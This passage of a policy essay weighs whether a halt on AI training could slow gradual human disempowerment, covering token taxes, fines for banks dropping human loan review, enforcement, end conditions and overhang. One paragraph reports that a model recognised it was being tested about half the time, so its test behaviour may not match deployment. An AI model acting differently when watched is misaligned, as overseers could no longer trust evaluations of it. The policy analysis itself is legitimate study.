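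Irwin and colleagues recognise that a state dependent on token taxes might become like an oil state, and they want governments to pass such taxes while those governments still have a reason to look after people. Early legislation might secure the money, but it wouldn't stop a later government from spending it on something else.

AI companies could evade the tax by reporting fewer tokens than they sold or by concealing the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that cloud companies count tokens independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. They concede that reliable independent counts and standard amounts don't exist yet, so for now auditors would need the inside access that companies are least willing to give. A firm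 could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, so no one would bill it for tokens.

### Two banks and a fine

Kulveit told CBS News that people who have to compete with machines will probably lose. Limits on AI use are meant to take some decisions out of that competition. To see what this requires, suppose only two banks serve a region, and loan officers at both review every application. Each bank earns $10 million a year. If one drops human review, it approves loans faster and earns $12 million, while the other loses borrowers and earns $4 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, they compete harder on price, and each earns $7 million.

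| One bank's profit | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps review | $10 million | $4 million |
| It drops review | $12 million | $7 million |

Each bank earns more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. So both drop it and end up with $7 million, though both would have preferred to stay at $10 million.

A fine can prevent this if the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance that the regulator finds out, is large enough. A bank gains $2 million by dropping review if its rival keeps it, and $3 million if its rival has already dropped it. An expected fine above $3 million therefore makes keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected fine of $2.5 million, each bank would keep review only if it trusted the other to do so.

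Now suppose that, with a better model, a bank that is the only one to drop review earns $20 million instead of $12 million. The gain from breaking the rule rises from $2 million to $10 million, so the expected fine has to exceed $10 million. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the actual fine must be more than $100 million, up from $30 million before. An unchanged law could therefore stop deterring violations.

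Real penalties can be much smaller. When California legislators introduced SB 947 in February 2026, it included a $500 civil penalty, according to BillTrack50. If each review took $100 of a manager's time, an employer would save money by skipping reviews unless the chance of a penalty was above one in five. Lawsuits and bad publicity could add to the cost of skipping reviews, but an employee may never learn that nobody read the file.

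Better AI could also change who wants the rule. In the original example, both banks would welcome a law that kept them at $10 million. But if better models let each earn $15 million after both had dropped review, both would want the law repealed. The loan officers would still want it, but both banks would lobby against it.

A halt could therefore make limits on use easier to maintain. If no better model arrived, the profit from breaking the rule would grow more slowly, and a given fine would deter banks for longer. The profit might still grow, because banks would learn to get more out of the models they had.

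Regulators in some industries can revoke licences, which is a stronger penalty than a fine. A banking licence that will bring in $10 million a year for 20 years is worth $200 million, ignoring interest. A one-in-ten chance of losing it has an expected cost of $20 million, enough to deter a bank even in the example with the better model. Limits on delegation will probably last longer in banking, medicine and law, where firms or professionals need a licence, than in marketing or software, where most don't.

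### Have costly limits lasted before?

The stopgap argument could be made against almost any expensive regulation, yet some have lasted for generations. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it in the United States. A company with a promising drug may lose years of sales while it runs trials. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall the recurring complaint that stricter review created a "drug lag" that deprived patients of useful treatments. The government has since sped up approval for some drugs, but it has kept the basic requirement.

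This is good evidence that firms don't always find a way around a limit that costs them a lot. But drug approval has advantages that human review of AI decisions lacks. Regulators assess one product before it goes on sale, instead of checking millions of decisions afterwards. Foreign companies that want to sell in the United States face the same delay as American ones. Drugs can also harm people in ways everybody recognises. Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. By contrast, if the regional bank stopped reviewing loans, its borrowers might just be pleased to get their money sooner.

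Regulators could copy some of these advantages by approving AI systems for particular uses before banks or hospitals bought them, and could make a maximum caseload for reviewers a condition of approval. They would find it harder to copy the public support that the thalidomide disaster created. Drug rules have also lasted in a society where officials, judges and voters had the influence to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken those same people, so the record since 1962 may be a poor guide to a time when governments need their citizens much less.

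### Would every country have to join?

Kulveit and colleagues say that the success of such limits will depend on international coordination. For many everyday decisions, though, a country can act alone. If it requires human review of every loan to its residents, it can hold foreign lenders to the same rule, as the United States applies its drug rules to imports. California did not wait for other states when its legislature approved SB 947, which the State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) said would be the first law of its kind in the nation. A halt depends more on other countries, because if one large country kept training, its better models could spread everywhere. A country that let machines approve its own loans, by contrast, would not prevent its neighbours from employing loan officers.

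A country will find it harder to limit AI use on its own if its firms sell abroad. A manufacturer whose staff must approve every purchase competes for the same orders as one whose AI buys parts in seconds. If the limits held a country's growth to 2% a year while a rival with an equally large economy grew at 5%, the rival's economy would be twice as large after about 24 years. Voters might accept this to keep their influence, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't.

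Governments that host AI companies may also put pressure on other governments. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They suggest that a group of countries introduce token taxes together, and point out that the EU passed its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. But the AI Act's oversight duties have been postponed, which shows that passing a law does not ensure it takes effect on time.

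A treaty limiting how armed forces use AI would be especially hard to reach. Countries that agreed to a halt could count one another's chips, but a data centre's records don't show whether a person made a decision or merely approved it. Suppose two rivals promise that an officer will decide on every target. If one side's officers start approving whatever the system proposes, they can act faster, and the other side may not find out until a war. The other side might let its own officers do the same in case this is already happening.

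## How would a halt end, and what harm could it do meanwhile?

Rivals that agreed to stop training would also have to agree on when to start again. If they had stopped because models were unsafe, they could resume once tests showed that people could control the models. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* describes Amodei's proposed slowdown as lasting until developers can credibly control how their models behave.

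Even this test is hard to carry out. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who checked GPT-6 Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, so good behaviour in a test may show little about behaviour elsewhere. Gradual disempowerment is harder still to test for, because examining a model may not reveal it. The regional bank's model approves loans exactly as the bank asks, so it could pass every such test, but even a year of studying it would not show whether anyone in the region still had a say over credit.

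Governments that halted training because of gradual disempowerment would have to examine society to decide when to resume, and there is no agreed measure of human influence. Without one, a halt could end too early or never. In 1974, biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments, and they resumed them after the 1975 Asilomar conference matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors shut for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and the last of the others closed in 2023. The biologists had a technical standard to meet. A dispute over human influence would probably be more like the German one, which was partly about which risks the public should accept.

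### What could count as an end condition?

A government could promise to keep the halt until it had built institutions that protect people's influence. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes using a slowdown to build ways of detecting secret AI development, independently assessing dangerous capabilities and monitoring incidents. These could all work, and a bank could still replace all its loan officers with AI. Preventing gradual disempowerment requires other institutions, such as a secure income for people whose work nobody needs and courts that can overrule automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* comes closer to this in its defense of Plan A, arguing that over a decade of slow AI development, legislatures and other bodies that still have power could write rules that let them keep it at the next stage.

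These institutions could not be fully tested during a halt, because the halt prevents the conditions they are meant for. Suppose parliament creates a citizens' dividend and pays it in full for ten years. The government still needs most people's work and taxes throughout, because the halt has kept AI from replacing workers. The payments would therefore not show that a government would keep paying people it no longer needed.

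Measured indicators have a different weakness because they may get worse during the halt. In the simple model of delegation, which uses invented numbers, delegation still passes 40% in year seven of a training pause. A government that promised to resume training only once delegation had stayed below 40% for a decade might therefore never resume it. AI companies eager to resume would also want the figures to look good, and a bank could help them by keeping a few officers to sign whatever its model decided, so that its decisions counted as human.

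Requiring public consent to end a halt would answer an objection in The Tribune, that companies which profit from AI shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts. It is also attractive because voting is a use of human influence. Voters might well refuse to resume development for now, since 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But a vote in America would not give anyone in India a say. Some voters would ask an AI assistant for advice, and its developer might profit if development resumed. And if people voted to resume and then lost their influence, they might not be able to reverse the decision.

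Carlsmith doubts that a single pause, followed by an unrestricted race, is the right way to think about restraint. He prefers rules that require developers to meet a standard at each new level of capability. To adapt this to gradual disempowerment, governments could allow one modest improvement, wait until firms and ministries had adopted it, and check that people could still take back what they had delegated before allowing the next. This would test institutions under something like real conditions, but it would be slow. At the adoption rate in the invented model, people need about eleven and a half years to close 90% of the gap that a new AI model opens.

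Countries would also have to agree on who judges whether an international halt can end. A developer that wants approval for its next model has to show assessors evidence that may reveal its methods, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that Chinese staff on an international body would pass these on. Assessors of human influence would need fewer technical secrets, but they would have to judge how much say citizens have in each country, and the Chinese government is unlikely to let foreigners do that.

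### How much time would people need?

Engineers might get a lot done in a short delay. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research because the easiest progress would come then. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the most ambitious level of Amodei's pacing plan is a speed limit on AI that builds improved versions of itself, which would slow progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

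Legislatures take longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the states did not ratify a constitutional amendment permitting one until 1913. Norway found its first big oil field in 1969 but did not create a fund to save the revenue until 1990, or pay any money into it until 1996. Governments can act much faster in an emergency, but gradual disempowerment may never reach a point where everyone agrees there is an emergency.

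Krueger objects to a pause by one country because it would be temporary. It might delay the race by a few months or years, and he thinks nobody can count on having the answers by then because "we don't even know what we need to figure out". This is especially true of gradual disempowerment, since even Kulveit and colleagues have no compelling picture of a solution.

A pause by one country could expire quickly. The Korea Times puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China. If the United States stopped training, China continued with a fifth as much capacity, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, China could, by rough arithmetic, make up the difference in about a year and a half without adding any chips.

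### How long could a halt last?

If both countries took part, a halt could last much longer. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing in Mint with Fithian and Holliday, thinks a hardwired pause could continue for "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 243-fold in five years and about 59,000-fold in ten.

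The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. This means the computation needed falls about 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Because these reductions compound, a range that looks modest over one year becomes enormous over a decade.

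Suppose an evader wants a model that, with today's methods, would need 100 times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. By Fithian's estimate for Astra, that would take about ten million chips four to six months. The table shows how many chips the evader would need later in a halt.

| Computation needed halves every | Yearly fall | Fall in five years | Chips after five years | Chips after ten years |
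|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 20-fold | 510,000 | 26,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 181-fold | 55,000 | 300 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 243-fold | 41,000 | 170 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 4,096-fold | 2,400 | 1 |

At the slowest rate, a ten-year halt looks feasible. An evader would still need 26,000 chips at the end of it, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. Those chips would cost about $1 billion at $40,000 each, the price Astral Codex Ten gives for an H100. At threefold a year, the evader would need only about $7 million worth of chips after ten years, which a medium-sized company could afford and perhaps hide.

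These figures are based on the assumption that past rates continue, but a halt might lower them. Carlsmith expects slower progress if fewer people work on making AI more capable and researchers have less computing power for experiments. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new method works, so a shortage of chips that can train would hold them back. But AI systems may speed up the search for better methods, and those systems would still be available under a halt that allows inference. Governments would also find research harder to monitor than chips, since it doesn't need conspicuous buildings.

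Regulators could respond by tightening the rules as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap in the MIRI draft treaty would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in just over four years to have the same effect. By then they would be policing university departments and small start-ups.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially a fair amount longer, but he doubts that it could do so for several decades. That may be enough time for a good deal of alignment research, but it is short for constitutional reform and even shorter for testing each new model on a whole society.

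### Would approved developers become monopolists?

A halt could also shift power among people while it lasts. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede in Mint that developers of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stops them from exploiting their position. If no newcomer may train a rival model, banks must choose among existing ones. A bank that has bought chips with one model built into their circuits can't switch without replacing the hardware. A few companies could then raise prices, and they would decide how thousands of banks assess borrowers.

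One reply is that racing ahead concentrates power too. Fist and Khan note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. If progress speeds up, the same delay will leave outsiders further behind, and a single company could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. Astral Codex Ten predicts that one company will win the present race, perhaps as Google won search, but that this winner would take the income that now goes to workers.

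Plan A is meant to prevent this by making companies publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with as much computing power could build a comparable one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. But newcomers can catch up under Plan A because it allows training under a rising ceiling, whereas a hardwired pause would gradually remove the chips they need. Publishing research would also help anyone evading the halt, which would shorten it. Astral Codex Ten also raises the concern that a less idealistic government might adopt the plan's ban on new openly downloadable models without its requirement to publish research.

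Regulators could instead treat approved developers like electricity companies, with price limits and a duty to serve every customer. That could deal with high prices fairly well, but it would give the government more say over what the models do, and so move some power from the companies to the state.

### How much would enforcement enlarge the state?

Advocates of a halt answer worries like Mattila's about government power by arguing that enforcement would affect very few people. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could prevent secret chip production with fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers.

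Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. This annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but it hasn't produced a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. In January 2026, the Trump administration introduced rules that require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and physical security, and hardly anyone called them tyrannical.

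This comparison is convincing for the first years of a halt. Carlsmith finds controls on computing power somewhat scary and thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary". How far enforcement has to reach depends on how long the halt lasts and how fast algorithms improve.

A government might have a reason to monitor personal computers in the sixth year of a halt that it didn't have in the first. The Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could arrange that in secret. But if methods had improved 243-fold by then, an evader would need only about one device in every 2,400 to 5,000. Linking them would still be very hard, since the largest training run spread across distant sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and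 even that used AI chips.

Carlsmith mentions safeguards such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates on which powers expire. Expiry dates are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment because the danger could outlast the powers. A legislature could renew the powers every few years, which would at least give citizens a regular chance to object while their objections still had influence.

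### Would people keep supporting it?

The benefits of a halt would be hard to see, because a worker who keeps her job may never know that a better model would have taken it. People could more easily blame the halt for its harms, such as the lack of a cure that they believe more advanced AI could have found. Fist and Khan list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the benefits that slower progress could delay.

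Carlsmith reports Bostrom's argument that, if only people now alive count, a slowdown that begins once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe should last a few years at most, even if it is perfectly run. Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend human life. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's assumed death rate is too high, gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. By his figures, about 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year. At that rate, about one in seven people alive at the start of a 20-year halt would die before it ended. Someone who expected AI to save most of them would need a very strong reason to support the halt.

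Carlsmith estimates that, for misaligned AI, each further year of a halt is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. Nobody has estimated how much a year of halted training would lower the risk from gradual disempowerment, and the reduction could be close to zero if governments did nothing with the year.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people must avoid the risks of AI to enjoy its benefits. Letting people keep using existing models is probably the best way to keep voters' support, though it also lets people keep losing influence. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest in Mint that countries could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research. A cancer project could then continue without giving any bank a better model.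 The staff of such a preserve would be among the few people still allowed to train AI, so other governments would want to watch them closely.

### What if it lapsed?

A halt might end because a government withdrew rather than because the conditions for lifting it had been met. AI companies could then apply several years of improved methods to whatever chips they had, and capability might jump. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A reader objected that many technologies advance only as fast as research does, whereas AI may depend mostly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

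The size of the jump would depend on the methods people had found. If a year of normal progress is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation, a 243-fold gain released all at once after five years would equal about 2.4 years of normal progress.

A jump like this could be very dangerous if the new models were hard to control. It might matter less for gradual disempowerment, because banks and ministries would still need time to adopt the models. In the invented model, 2.4 years of progress would raise the share of tasks that AI could do from 50% to 74% overnight, and people would delegate about eight percentage points more of their tasks over the following year. If the pause had continued, they would have delegated only three points more. With no pause at all, they would also have delegated about eight points more in the sixth year, but starting from a higher level.

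Institutions might cope worse than the model implies. A regulator that had spent five years learning how banks use one set of AI models would face several new ones within months, while rival banks hurried to buy them. Advocates of a hardwired pause expect a slower restart, because by the time the pause ended, chips that can't train new models would have replaced most of those that can. Manufacturers would need time to change production back, and governments could use that time to limit how quickly training resumed. This protection would be weak in the first years of the pause, when most of the old chips would still be in place.
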